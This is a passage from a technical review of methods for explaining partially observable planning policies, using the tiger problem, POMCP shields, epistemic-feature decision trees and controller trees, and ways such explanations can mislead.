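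Even if all the assumptions hold, the program finds only the weights closest to the agent's that fit the user's preferred action. A user who didn't mind the tiger at all would also get an estimate of 22. If the user differs from the agent only in this weight, the program should report that the user's weight is 22 or less. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of weights fit a single action and that the estimate can be poor when the user's weights are far from the agent's. They suggest several rounds of explanation and feedback but present only the one example.

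More observations can help separate beliefs from objectives. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a learned model that predicts where an observed agent is going and represents its beliefs and desires separately. With half the agent's path visible, the researchers changed the model's inputs so that the agent would believe its real goal was closed and similar places were open, but kept its desires the same. The predicted probability of the real goal fell reliably for agents that the model hadn't seen in training, though by less than when the researchers changed the desires.

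When the user is present, it is simpler to ask them how sure they are of where the tiger is. If they say 85%, the inferred penalty is worth discussing. If they say 99%, the program should show them the sounds it has heard.

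## What do many belief histories show about the whole policy?

To predict how a robot will behave tomorrow, an engineer needs a description of its whole policy, not just an explanation of one decision. A planner such as POMCP never produces an explicit policy, so the only trace of it is a record of beliefs and the actions the planner chose at them. Other planners produce a complete policy, but as a long list of alpha-vectors or a controller whose nodes are labelled only with numbers. Researchers have tried to turn both kinds of output into rules that a person can read.

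### Fitting a rule to recorded decisions

Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, divide the work between an expert, who writes the form of a rule, and a solver, which fills in the numbers. In the tiger problem, the expert knows that the agent should listen until it is fairly sure and then open a door, but not how sure POMCP has to be. The expert therefore writes a template with two unknown thresholds:

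- Listen if and only if neither door has a probability above $x_1$ of being safe.
- Open a door if and only if its probability of being safe is at least $x_2$.
- $x_2$ must be above 0.9.

The last line is a hard constraint, so the finished rule has to satisfy it. The first two lines may have exceptions, because a short rule rarely matches everything a planner does. For every recorded decision $t$ and every action $a$ in the template, the program gives the solver a clause

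$$r_{a,t} \lor e_{a,t}$$

where $r_{a,t}$ is true if the rule and the planner agree on whether to take action $a$, and $e_{a,t}$ marks an exception. The solver then looks for the thresholds that need the fewest exceptions. Logicians call this a MAX-SMT problem, short for maximum satisfiability modulo theories, where the "theory" here is ordinary arithmetic. If several thresholds do equally well, the solver chooses the ones closest to the recorded beliefs.

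Suppose the records come from an agent following the best policy described in the first section. It listens at beliefs of 0.500, 0.850 and 0.970 and opens a door at 0.995. The solver would return "listen up to 0.970, open from 0.995" with no exceptions. The policy's real boundary is at 0.976, but the agent never holds a belief between 0.970 and 0.995, so more records would not show where in that range the boundary lies. If the agent once opened a door at 0.850 by mistake, the hard constraint would prevent the solver from lowering $x_2$ to fit that decision, and the solver would treat the decision as an exception.

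Some exceptions are near misses and others are real errors. To separate them, the program generates random beliefs that satisfy the rule and finds the one nearest to each exception. It measures the distance between two beliefs $P$ and $Q$ with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical beliefs to 1 for beliefs that share no possible state:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{P_i}-\sqrt{Q_i}\right)^2}$$

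The program flags an exception as an unexpected decision if the distance is at least a chosen tolerance $\tau$.

### Finding a planner's mistakes

To test the method on a planner that makes mistakes, Mazzi and colleagues lowered POMCP's exploration constant $c$, which should equal the range of possible rewards (110 in the tiger problem). If $c$ is too low, the planner settles on an action before trying the others often enough. This error is realistic because engineers set the constant by hand.

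With $c = 40$, one record of 2,659 decisions gave the rule "listen up to 0.847, open from 0.966". The rule had 1,058 exceptions, of which the program flagged 637. The flagged decisions included opening a door at a belief of 0.5, without any evidence, and opening one at 0.860. One exception the program didn't flag was a decision to listen at 0.8471, just above the threshold. Mazzi and colleagues compared the flagged decisions with an exact solution of the problem and found that these decisions matched the planner's mistakes perfectly.

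Mazzi and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.847 and 0.966 to a lack of recorded beliefs in that range, but the record includes a door opened at 0.860. A more likely reason is that the faulty planner sometimes listened and sometimes opened a door after a single sound, so no threshold could fit both actions.

The upper threshold, 0.966, corresponds to a lead of two sounds. Under the exact solution that Mazzi and colleagues used, the planner evidently opens a door at this lead, as it does in Kaelbling and colleagues' version of the problem but not in the simplified one. A fitted rule gives the belief at which the planner opens a door, but it can't settle whether a lead of two sounds is enough to justify opening one.

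Over 50 records for each setting, Mazzi and colleagues compared their method with isolation forest, a standard program that looks for unusual data points and uses no expert knowledge. The scores are average precision, which reaches 1 if a method ranks every mistake above every correct decision:

| Exploration constant | Wrong decisions | Fitted rule | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.986 | 0.057 |
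| 65 | 2.0% | 0.999 | 0.539 |
| 40 | 23.7% | 0.987 | 0.333 |

The comparison mainly shows how much the expert's knowledge helps. Isolation forest treats rare decisions as suspicious, which doesn't work when almost a quarter of all decisions are wrong. But in every mistake that Mazzi and colleagues describe, the agent opened a door when its belief was below the expert's own minimum of 0.9. An engineer could have found these mistakes by searching the records for such decisions, without fitting anything.

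The fitted numbers matter more when the expert can't guess them. In another problem, a robot drives along a path of eight segments, each clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. It chooses between three speeds without being able to see how obstructed a segment is. The expert expects the robot to go fast only when it is confident that the segment is clear.

In *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023) fitted such a rule to 3,500 decisions by a slightly misconfigured planner. Under the rule, the robot goes fast if it believes the probability that the segment is clear is at least 0.910, or the probability that it is heavily obstructed is at most 0.011. Only 33 decisions broke the rule, and the program flagged four. In one, the robot went fast although it considered the three possibilities about equally likely.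 This problem is too large to solve exactly, so the researchers had to judge the flagged decisions by hand.

They also tried two problems in which the template uses more than a single probability from the belief:

- A robot on an 11 × 11 grid decides whether to sample rocks that may be worthless. The template says that it samples a rock if it is standing on one, hasn't already sampled it, and believes it valuable with a probability of at least $u$, where $u$ must be at least 0.8. With 262,144 particles, the fitted $u$ is 0.835. With 32,768 particles or fewer it is 0.800 or 0.801, which is simply the expert's minimum. The number of rocks the robot sampled below the threshold rose from 0 with 32,768 particles to 237 with 2,048.
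- A robot with an uncertain battery level decides whether to recharge before driving on. Each segment of its route uses a unit of charge with probability 0.8. If the next station is three segments away, a robot with two units left fails if the first two segments both use one, so it succeeds with probability 0.36. The template averages such figures over the belief, and the robot recharges if the result is below $u$. The fitted $u$ was 0.99 for all three values of the exploration constant, including two that made the planner perform badly.

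The rule "recharge unless you are 99% sure of reaching the next station" summarizes well a policy that nobody wrote down. But the method relied on an expert to know that the chance of reaching the next station was the right quantity to look at. Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge that experts may not know the right template or may build their own bias into it. They point to another method that learns rules directly from the records, but it needs far more data.

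### Using the rule as a shield

A rule that identifies bad decisions in a record can also prevent new ones. Mazzi and colleagues build the fitted rule into POMCP as a shield, which checks every action against the current belief before each search. An action is allowed if the template has no rule for it, if the belief satisfies its rule, or if the belief is within the tolerance $\tau$ of one that does. POMCP then searches as usual but considers only the allowed actions for its first move. If no action is allowed, the agent takes a default one that the expert considers safe, such as listening.

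The program fits the rule to records of the same faulty planner that it will later correct. This can work because the solver treats the planner's mistakes as exceptions. The table gives the average discounted return for some of the settings:

| Problem and setting | Without shield | With shield | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, correct constant | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 |
| Tiger, constant of 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 |
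| Rocks, 2,048 particles | 8.83 | 10.25 | 237 |
| Speed, correct constant | 24.72 | 26.05 | 7 |
| Speed, constant of 50 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 171 |
| Battery, correct constant | 46.79 | 48.82 | 6 |
| Battery, constant of 5 | 30.29 | 42.52 | 155 |

In the tiger problem, the template covers every action, so the shield restores the correct policy completely. In the speed problem, it covers only the fastest speed. With a constant of 50, the planner also makes bad choices between the other two speeds, which the shield can't correct, and the small improvement isn't statistically significant. In the rock problem, POMCP does as well with the shield and 2,048 particles as it does with 4,096 particles and no shield, and it takes a little over half the time.

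Mazzi and colleagues also want the shield to limit risk. In the speed problem, the chance of a collision at the highest speed is 2.8% in a clear segment, 11% in a lightly obstructed one and 25% in a heavily obstructed one. They add a hard constraint keeping the risk below 5%, and state that the fitted rule's worst-case risk is 3.3%.

This is wrong because the risk calculation covers only a belief exactly on both thresholds, and the rule joins its two conditions with "or". A robot that believes a segment is 99% likely to be lightly obstructed and 1% likely to be heavily obstructed satisfies the second condition, so the shield lets it go fast, with a collision risk of 11%. If the template used "and" instead, the calculation would cover the worst belief the rule allows.

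The tolerance weakens the limit further. With the $\tau$ of 0.10 that Mazzi and colleagues use for their shields, the threshold of 0.966 for opening a door becomes about 0.90 in practice. This does no harm in the tiger problem, where no beliefs fall between the two thresholds, but in other problems some might. Mazzi and colleagues report only returns, not collisions, for the shielded runs in the speed problem, so their results don't show how often the robot exceeded the limit.

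A shield also changes how a program should explain a single decision. POMCP drops a blocked action before it searches, so it has no value for that action to compare with the chosen action's value. If a user asks why the agent didn't open the door, the faithful answer is that the rule didn't allow it. Because the shield applies only to the first move of each simulation, the action values may also depend on later actions that the shield will block during execution.

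### When single probabilities are not enough

Mazzi and colleagues leave the choice of quantities to the expert, whereas Laforest, Buffet and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Interpretation of POMDP Policies*, generate them automatically. They start with true-or-false features of the state, such as "the treasure is at (0, 0)", and combine up to three of them with "and" or "or". The probability of each combination under the belief is an epistemic feature. They then rewrite a finished policy as a rule over these probabilities.

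Their example shows why it needs combinations. A state has two features, $x$ and $y$, each true or false. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends with $x$ and $y$ equal. It has three actions. "Check" reveals whether they are equal, "switch" reverses $x$, and "wait" does nothing. At first, all four states are equally likely, so after checking, the agent knows whether the features are equal but not the value of either one.

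The agent can therefore hold three beliefs. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action values under the best policy are:

| Belief | P(x) | P(y) | P(x and y) | Check | Switch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four states equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 9.50 | 9.05 | 9.05 |
| Unequal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.00 | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

The probabilities of $x$ and $y$ are one half in every row, yet the agent must check in the first and switch in the second. No rule that looks only at these two numbers can do both. The probability that $x$ and $y$ both hold is different in each row, so that number alone is enough to recover the policy. Laforest and colleagues give this decision tree: if P(x and y) is 0, switch; if it is above 0 but at most 0.25, check; otherwise wait. (Solinas and colleagues make the same point in *Belief Embedding Tree Search*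 with their two cells, where only the joint probability shows whether both can be occupied.)

In general, the method has four steps:

- Solve the POMDP and collect every belief the agent can reach under the resulting policy, along with all the actions that are best at that belief.
- Calculate the epistemic features of each belief.
- Group the beliefs whose features are all the same, and look for an action that is best for the whole group. If some group has no such action, the features can't express the policy, and the program has to allow larger combinations.
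- Fit a decision tree, or a table of weights, that gives a correct action for every group.

With only P(x) and P(y), the example fails at the third step because all three beliefs fall into one group and no single action is best for all of them. Combinations of all the features always succeed if the features distinguish every pair of states, because the program can then recover the whole belief from them.

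The resulting tree is exact for the beliefs the program collected, but a reader can easily mistake its rules for general ones. For example, "Switch if $x$ and $y$ are certainly not both true" would be wrong if the agent knew that both were false, because they would then be equal and it should leave them alone. The agent never reaches that belief in this problem. The probability that $x$ and $y$ are equal would give a rule that also works for that belief, but it isn't one of the method's simple combinations.

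The weights can be misleading too. In this version, each action's score is a weighted sum of the features, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action. For the example, Laforest and colleagues give "check" a weight of 1 on P(x and y) and "switch" a weight of 0.1 on P(x). They interpret the second weight to mean that the agent should be more inclined to switch the more it believes $x$. But P(x) is 0.5 at all three beliefs, so the weight only adds a constant 0.05 to the score for switching. The scores give the correct actions, but the agent's belief in $x$ doesn't influence the policy.

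### Tests against finite-state controllers

Laforest and colleagues compared their trees and weights with finite-state controllers for the same policies on four families of puzzles: a treasure hunt among monsters called Wumpuses, rock sampling, Mastermind and Minesweeper. The size of every representation grew roughly in proportion to the number of beliefs. Controllers were generally the smallest, but trees that used combinations of up to three features were about as small, and were smaller for Minesweeper. The trees took about as long to compute as the controllers.

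Single features were enough for most of these problems. They failed to express the policy in only 0.72% of the Mastermind instances, and pairs of features removed those failures. The slides of a talk by Laforest, Buffet and colleagues (2025), also called *Post-Hoc Interpretation of POMDP policies*, show how single features could fail in the treasure hunt. The treasure is equally likely to be in either of two cells, and a Wumpus is equally likely to be in either of two others. Two beliefs can share these probabilities and differ only in which treasure position goes with which Wumpus position, so the safe way to the treasure may differ.

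These problems were all small, with at most a few hundred beliefs, and the number of features grows quickly. Twenty features of the state produce 2,680 different probabilities if the program combines up to three at a time, and 19,800 if it also allows "not". Laforest and colleagues concede in the slides that features built this way may not be the most informative or the easiest to interpret. They argue against controllers because a node is only a label, while "the probability that the treasure is at (0, 0)" means something to a reader, but they didn't test this on readers.

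When several actions are equally good, the program picks one at random before it fits the tree. In the four-state example, the tree gives "wait" as the action once the features are equal, although checking again would be just as good. A user who asks why the agent didn't check could think that checking would have been a mistake.

### Decision trees inside a controller

A finite-state controller works without a belief, so a program can't describe its policy with probabilities. Each node has one table that gives an action for every observation and another that gives the next node. The second table is usually much larger because the next node can depend on the observations both before and after the action.

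Azeem and colleagues replace each table with a decision tree. The observations must consist of named variables, such as "can go left" or "fuel tank full". The program treats the rows of a table as examples and chooses the question about these variables that best separates rows with different answers. It splits each group again until all its rows have the same answer. In machine learning, programmers usually stop earlier so that the tree will generalise, but here the tree has to match the table exactly. A reader who wants only the main pattern can ignore the lower branches.

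On one set of benchmarks, the trees for changing nodes were on average 13.5 times smaller than the tables, and the trees for actions were 1.7 times smaller. On a second set, the factors were 5.5 and 1.7. For some controllers, Azeem and colleagues shrink the trees further with a "skip" step. These controllers build a solution backwards from the goal, so a later node often has to jump to one of many earlier nodes. With the skip step, the controller moves back one node at a time without acting until it reaches the right one, so each tree has only two possible answers, stay or move back. For a controller with ten nodes, this lowers the number of different answers in the trees from 45 to 18.

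The averages hide large differences between problems. For changing nodes, the sizes in four of the benchmarks are:

| Problem | Rows in tables | Nodes in trees | Nodes in trees with skip step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, size 6 | 24 | 9 | 9 |
| Avoid, size 6 | 121,837 | 1,381 | 945 |
| Evade, size 6 | 296,100 | 14,003 | 8,607 |
| Intercept, size 7 | 176,714 | 19,551 | 11,549 |

Azeem and colleagues measure how easy a tree is to understand by its size. Reducing 296,100 rows to 14,003 nodes is a large improvement for a computer, but 14,003 nodes are still too many for a person to read. They therefore also present case studies, which give a better idea of what the trees can explain.

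In the maze where a mouse looks for cheese, the variable "can go up" doesn't appear in any tree, so a reader sees at once that the policy doesn't use it. The two nodes are also easy to interpret. In the first, the mouse goes up and left until it reaches a recognisable place. In the second, it goes right and then down to the cheese.

The second case study is a rover that has to cross a slippery 6 × 6 grid with little fuel. The tree for its controller's first node looks like a list of unrelated conditions. Tracing it shows that the rover goes south, then east, then north to the wall and west to the wall, returning to the refuelling station where it started. It repeats this circuit until a slip happens to carry it to a second station. After it refuels there, the controller changes node, and the rover goes south and then east to its goal. Azeem and colleagues worked this out by hand. They found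 that the trees translate easily into sentences, but a person still has to recognise that the sentences describe a repeated circuit.

In the obstacle problem, the trees explain almost nothing. A robot that can detect only obstacles and the exit takes one step south, three west and three south, then goes east until it gets out. This works from any of its four possible starting cells. Each node's action tree is a single direction, and the nodes only count steps. Explaining why the sequence is safe requires the map, which isn't in the controller.

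The fourth case is a model of diagnosing and treating heart disease. The tree for the first node starts with an electrocardiogram and recommends an invasive procedure only after a positive stress test. Later nodes choose between treatments at random with fixed probabilities. Azeem and colleagues suggest reading a higher probability as a preference for that treatment. This is doubtful, because the solver uses random choices for the parts of the problem that it hasn't explored, so the probabilities may reflect only where it stopped.

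### Comparing the three methods

The methods start from different things, which largely determines what their results are good for:

| | Fitted rule | Epistemic features | Trees in a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Recorded beliefs and actions, and an expert's template | The model, a solved policy and features of the state | A controller, and observations made up of named variables |
| Exact? | No, it allows exceptions | Yes, apart from the choice between equally good actions | Yes |
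| Where it holds | At most of the recorded beliefs, for the actions in the template | At every belief collected from the policy | For every history the controller can meet |

Only the fitted rule works for POMCP on large problems, because it needs nothing but records. It is also the only one of the three that can expose a mistake, since it expresses what the expert expected and the decisions that don't fit are listed as exceptions. The other two reproduce the policy faithfully, so if the policy opens a door too early, the tree contains the same decision and the reader has to notice the error. The fitted rule and the tree of epistemic features both give answers for beliefs outside the record, but nothing in the record supports those answers.

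A controller doesn't have this problem, but its description depends more closely on the sensors. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version of the tiger problem, the controller grows from five nodes to eleven when the agent's hearing becomes less reliable, so anyone who had learned to read the smaller one would have to start again. The rule "open a door once you are 95% sure" describes both policies, because the agent opens a door at 0.970 with the better hearing and at 0.957 with the worse. But to predict what the agent will do after hearing the tiger on the left three times, a reader can follow the controller directly, whereas using the rule requires first working out what the agent would believe.

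## What can these explanations hide about the policy?

A rule can match every recorded decision and still predict the next one wrongly. Explanations of single decisions can also mislead. Even when their numbers come directly from the planner, a user may draw the wrong conclusions about how the agent would behave elsewhere, how good its estimates were, or what the world is like. Engineers can test for most of these problems, but no single test finds all of them.

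### Policies that a record can't tell apart

Suppose one agent in the tiger problem opens a door when it is at least 90% sure, and another when it is at least 96.5% sure. With a starting belief of 0.5 and a sensor that is right 85% of the time, neither agent ever holds a belief between 0.85 and 0.970. Both listen at 0.85 and open a door at 0.970, so their behaviour is the same however many episodes an engineer records.

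If the sensor wears out and is right only 80% of the time, and both agents take this into account, two agreeing sounds give a belief of 0.941. The first agent opens a door and the second listens again:

| Sensor accuracy | Threshold | Lead needed to open | Average number of sounds | Chance of meeting the tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.90 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0% |
| 85% | 0.965 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0% |
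| 80% | 0.90 | 2 | 2.9 | 5.9% |
| 80% | 0.965 | 3 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

A different starting belief would also separate them. With the original sensor, an agent that starts 70% sure the tiger is on the left becomes 93.0% sure after one sound from the left.

The original records show only that the threshold is above 0.85 and no higher than 0.970. A program that reports a single number from that range is guessing, so it should report the range. (A record that keeps only the probability of each feature, not the whole belief, hides even more, as the example with $x$ and $y$ in the previous section showed.)

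Two agents can also take the same actions for different reasons. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) studies agents that earn a bonus for learning, equal to the expected drop in their uncertainty in nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information). In the simplified tiger problem, this bonus wouldn't change what the agent does. The agent already listens until one side leads by three, and the bonus only makes listening more attractive. At a lead of three, opening the door is better than listening by 1.39, and only 0.034 nats of uncertainty remain, so the bonus is too small to change the decision. The ordinary agent listens only to choose a better door, while the other also listens for the bonus, and an engineer would have to look at the reward function to tell them apart. In one of the paper's test problems, where the penalty for a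 wrong choice is no larger than the reward for a right one, the bonus makes the agent gather more information than is worthwhile.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found the same problem in learned policies. They trained 100 neural networks on the same data to drive a simulated taxi, then compared them using a model checker, a program that works out every situation a policy can reach. 82 networks behaved identically and always completed the required five jobs, but they differed in how sensitive they were to each input. Fuel, for example, ranked second in some networks and third in others. When five of the networks had to complete seven jobs, their probability of success ranged from 0 to 1.

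Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations are "underdetermined" when several policies behave identically. They let their taxis see the full state, and they leave the question of how the rankings relate to particular changes in the task to future work. The experiment therefore shows that identical behaviour can hide important differences, but it does not show that the rankings reveal those differences.

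Storing the action values isn't enough to show what future the agent expected. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, give an example with two routes that both end in a reward of 2. Both first moves have a value of 2, so the values don't show which route the agent expected to follow. They therefore record, during learning, how often the agent expects to visit each state. Multiplying these figures by the rewards and adding them up gives the action value, which guarantees that the two records agree. A program running a planner like POMCP doesn't have to save the whole search tree, because it can rebuild the same tree later from the particles, the random seed and the number of simulations.

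### Approximate beliefs and sampled trees

The numbers an online planner stores are estimates. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) separates four sources of error: learning the model from limited data, representing the belief with particles, estimating values by simulation, and simplifying the planning problem. An explanation usually presents one belief and one set of action values, which combine the effects of all four errors.

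A particle filter can lose a possible state altogether. After two sounds from the left, the exact probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.970. If the filter holds 100 particles drawn independently from this belief, there is about a 5% chance that none of them has the tiger on the right. The agent is then certain that the tiger is on the left and opens the right-hand door, although at 0.970 the best policy would listen again. Even if the agent kept listening and heard five sounds from the right, it would remain certain, because POMCP makes its new particles from the old ones and the tiger doesn't move. An exact update would put the probability that the tiger is on the right at 0.995.

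Silver and Veness note that this can happen in long runs, and they add new particles by randomly changing existing ones. *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) describes adding particles that match the latest action and observation. Both repairs change the belief without new evidence. For example, if a program replaces 10 of 1,000 particles with random ones after every sound, about five of the new ones will have the tiger on the right, and the agent can never become much more than 99.5% sure that it is on the left. The explanation should list these replacements separately from the sounds.

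To check for lost particles, the program can recompute the belief from the recorded observations, exactly if possible and otherwise with many more particles. The explanation needs both the stored belief, which explains why the agent acted, and the recomputed one, which shows whether the evidence justified the action.

The same problem occurs deeper in the search tree. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) notes that the number of particles in a node of POMCP's tree depends on how often the simulations reached that node. At a belief of 0.85 with two decisions left, an agent that listens has a 2.25% chance of meeting the tiger. If the planner simulates this plan 100 times, there is about a 10% chance that none of the simulations includes the tiger, and about a 19% chance that at least four do. Two runs could therefore both choose to listen, but one explanation would put the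 plan's risk at zero and the other at 4% or more.

When two actions have similar values, the planner's choice can change from run to run. At a belief of 0.970 with three decisions left, listening is better than opening the right-hand door by only 0.29. Individual simulations vary much more than this, because opening the door gives either 10 or −100. If the planner simulates each action 1,000 times and always acts correctly afterwards, opening the door will look better in about a third of runs. About 21,000 simulations of each action would reduce the standard error of the difference to half the true gap. An explanation should therefore include the number of simulations and the standard error with each action value. If the gap is within the noise, it should make clear that the planner couldn't distinguish the two actions.

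### Measuring what an agent's prior knowledge does

In *Explaining the influence of prior knowledge on POMCP policies*, Castellini, Marchesini and colleagues (2020) examine how better information changes POMCP's beliefs and actions. Their robot has a speed problem like the one in the previous section, on a path of four segments. Each segment's difficulty depends on how many obstacles it contains. They compare a standard planner with one that knows two particular segments have a 0.9 probability of being equally difficult, and with one that knows the difficulty of every segment.

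Their first measure is the distance between the belief and the true state. If the difficulty levels are 0, 1 and 2, $f_j$ is the true difficulty of segment $j$, and the belief gives probability $p_i$ to a possible set of difficulties $f_{ij}$, the distance is

$$d = \sum_i p_i \sum_j |f_j - f_{ij}|$$

The second measure is the mutual information between the difficulty $f$ of a segment and the robot's speed $a$ in it:

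$$I = \sum_{a,f} p(a,f)\log\frac{p(a,f)}{p(a)\,p(f)}$$

This is zero if the speed is unrelated to the difficulty, and higher if the robot adapts its speed. As the planners' prior knowledge increased, the distance fell and the mutual information rose. The researchers also counted how often each planner chose each speed in the easiest segments, using 32,768 simulations per decision:

| Planner | Fast | Medium | Slow | Share fast |
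|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | 22 | 12 | 28 | 35% |
| Partial knowledge | 61 | 18 | 53 | 46% |
| Full knowledge | 86 | 19 | 4 | 79% |

In these segments, driving fast never causes a collision and always takes the least time, so choosing either of the other two speeds is a mistake. The planner with full knowledge still chose a slower speed 23 times out of 109. Its belief was perfect, so the search must have caused these errors. Castellini and colleagues reasonably attribute the differences between the planners to their knowledge, but better knowledge would not remove the remaining mistakes.

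The comparison has other weaknesses. Each planner had only 20 runs per setting, and the paths varied, so one planner encountered more than twice as many easy stretches as another. The mutual information also depends on the path, and it is zero even for a perfect driver if all segments are equally difficult. A correct belief update can also leave the belief far from the true state. For example, an agent that has heard one misleading sound should believe with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the wrong side.

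A plot of one run shows the effect of the prior knowledge more clearly. The robot's prior held that the second and fourth segments were probably alike, so observations made while driving through the second also updated its belief about the fourth. An explanation that listed only observations made in the fourth segment would omit the reason for the robot's belief about that segment.

### When the model is wrong

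Errors in the agent's model carry over into even exact calculations. Suppose the agent assumes that each sound is right 85% of the time, but the true figure is 70%. After three sounds from the left, it calculates a belief of 0.995 that the tiger is on the left and opens the right-hand door because that has the higher action value. The belief and action value faithfully explain the decision, but the true probability that the tiger is on the left is only 0.927, so the risk of finding it behind the right-hand door is 7.3%, not the 0.5% the agent calculated. At the start of an episode, the agent expects a total reward of 3.77, but its policy earns −3.84 on average.

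Some errors come from things the model leaves out, and the program can't discover these errors by checking its own arithmetic. *CAR-DESPOT* (2023) argues that standard POMDP planners can choose badly when an unobserved factor influences several of the things they model. Baier and colleagues say it is an open question how to explain events that the system's model didn't capture.

An explanation can at least include how wrong the model could be before the policy becomes unacceptable. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for the observation model. The designer chooses the lowest acceptable value for the policy. Among all observation models whose probabilities differ from the assumed ones by at most $\delta$, the program then finds the one under which the policy does worst. The policy's value under that model cannot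 rise as $\delta$ grows, so the program can find the largest acceptable $\delta$ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

The tiger policy's value falls to zero when the sensor's true accuracy is about 75%. If the designer requires a value of at least zero, the policy can tolerate an error of just under 10 percentage points in the assumed accuracy. The user can then judge whether the sensor might be that bad.

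This calculation assumes that the error stays the same. Kraske and colleagues also consider errors that depend on the history, which can do more damage. For policies in the form of finite-state controllers, they show that the error needs to depend only on the controller's node, not the whole history, which makes the calculation much faster. Their method handles problems with tens of thousands of states, but it covers only errors in the observation model, so it wouldn't detect that the tiger can move.

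### Choosing what to show

An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose the agent has heard left, left, right, and its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85. A program could explain this belief using only the first sound, by reporting that the agent heard the tiger on the left and that its hearing is right 85% of the time. Both statements are true and together they give the correct belief, but the user doesn't learn that the agent later heard a contradictory sound.

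An explanation can therefore select evidence misleadingly even when that evidence adds up to the belief. A better explanation would include how many observations it omits and the total weight on each side, here 3.47 for the left and 1.73 for the right.

The choice of foil can mislead too. At a belief of 0.85 with two decisions left, listening is better than opening the left-hand door by 87, but hardly anyone would consider opening that door. The relevant comparison is with opening the right-hand door, where the difference is 9.98. For predicted paths, the program should also give the total probability of the branches it leaves out.

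In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses what to report from a saved search tree. The agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it and can see where it is. In the published example, a user asks why the agent moved left. The explanation compares this with moving down and right but doesn't mention the fourth direction. It also puts the risk of moving down at 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. The risk of moving left is 58.4%, so the user can't tell whether left was safer than down. Lu and colleagues discuss the missing direction but not the conflicting figures.

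The system can also run extra simulations if the user asks about an action that the planner hardly tried. These help the user judge the action, but the planner didn't have their results when it chose. If they show that the neglected action is better, the faithful explanation of the choice is that the planner hadn't explored that action enough. A program should therefore keep the original search tree separate from anything added later.

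### Testing an explanation

Thresholds of 0.90 and 0.965 both fit the recorded behaviour perfectly, so checking an explanation against that behaviour isn't enough. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about explanations of language models. One kind of test checks whether the model's internal state can be reconstructed from the explanation. Another changes the state and checks whether the model responds as the explanation implies. Only the second can distinguish explanations that fit the original state equally well but predict different responses.

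For a planner, the corresponding test is to change the belief and plan again. If the explanation given is that the agent listened because it was only 85% sure, an engineer can replace the particles so that 99% have the tiger on the left. With two decisions left, the agent should now open the right-hand door. If it still listens, either the explanation is wrong or the search is too noisy, and repeating the search can help determine which. If it opens the door, the belief affected the decision. But the test doesn't show that the original belief was justified, and the agent with the learning bonus would pass it too.

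Studies of learned agents use related tests:

- *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes removing the inputs or steps that an explanation calls critical and measuring how much worse the agent performs. Like deletion in the tiger problem, this can give redundant evidence too little credit.
- *Learning to Seek Evidence* (2025) applies this idea to image regions. It masks only regions that the agent actually used in its decision, because a region that a tool can find may not have influenced the agent.
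- *Why2Speak* (2026) cuts an agent's written reasoning short or replaces it with neutral filler to see whether the decision depends on it.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that tests of this kind require a model whose training covered the altered states. A learned policy may respond arbitrarily to a belief unlike any in its training. POMCP avoids this problem because it plans afresh from whatever particles it receives.

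To find errors in the model, an engineer has to compare its predictions with what happens. After one sound from the left, the agent predicts another with probability 0.745. If it actually hears correctly only 70% of the time, the second sound will match the first in just 58% of cases. Over 100 episodes, that shortfall would be nearly four standard errors, so the engineer could find the error without opening a door.

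Correct predictions of the sounds don't prove that the model is right. If the sensor is wrong 85% of the time, successive sounds agree as often as if it were right 85% of the time, but the agent will usually open the tiger's door. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) reports that a standard learning method consistently found models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities. Engineers also have to check the rewards, but these test only the actions the agent takes, so the predictions for the foil remain untested.

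Some planners make this comparison while they run. The robot planner in *EMPIRIC* (2026) explicitly predicts what each skill will achieve and checks the result. If it predicts that two glued blocks will rise together but they separate, it stops and may revise its model of the glue. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026), a planner for a simulated cube-handling task failed in 52 of 150 episodes. In 35 of these, the cost it predicted when it replanned after acting was more than five times its original prediction. The other 17 failures did not show this increase. The same model made both predictions, so comparing them can miss an error that affects both equally.

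A model that predicts more accurately on average can also lead to worse decisions. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared several learned models using the same planner in a simulated navigation problem with moving obstacles. The planner collided in 38% of episodes when it used a model with a mean squared prediction error of 0.898, but in only 14% when it used a less accurate model with an error of 1.470.

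Repeating the search with new random seeds shows how much of an explanation is sampling noise. The program should report how often the same action is chosen and how much the risk estimates vary. If twenty searches all choose to listen, that is good evidence that the choice is stable, but up to 14% of searches could still choose something else (at 95% confidence). If the particle filter has lost a possible state, every search from the saved particles will repeat the error, so the engineer must rerun the filter as well. Changing the seeds won't reveal an incorrect sensor accuracy, because every run uses the same model.

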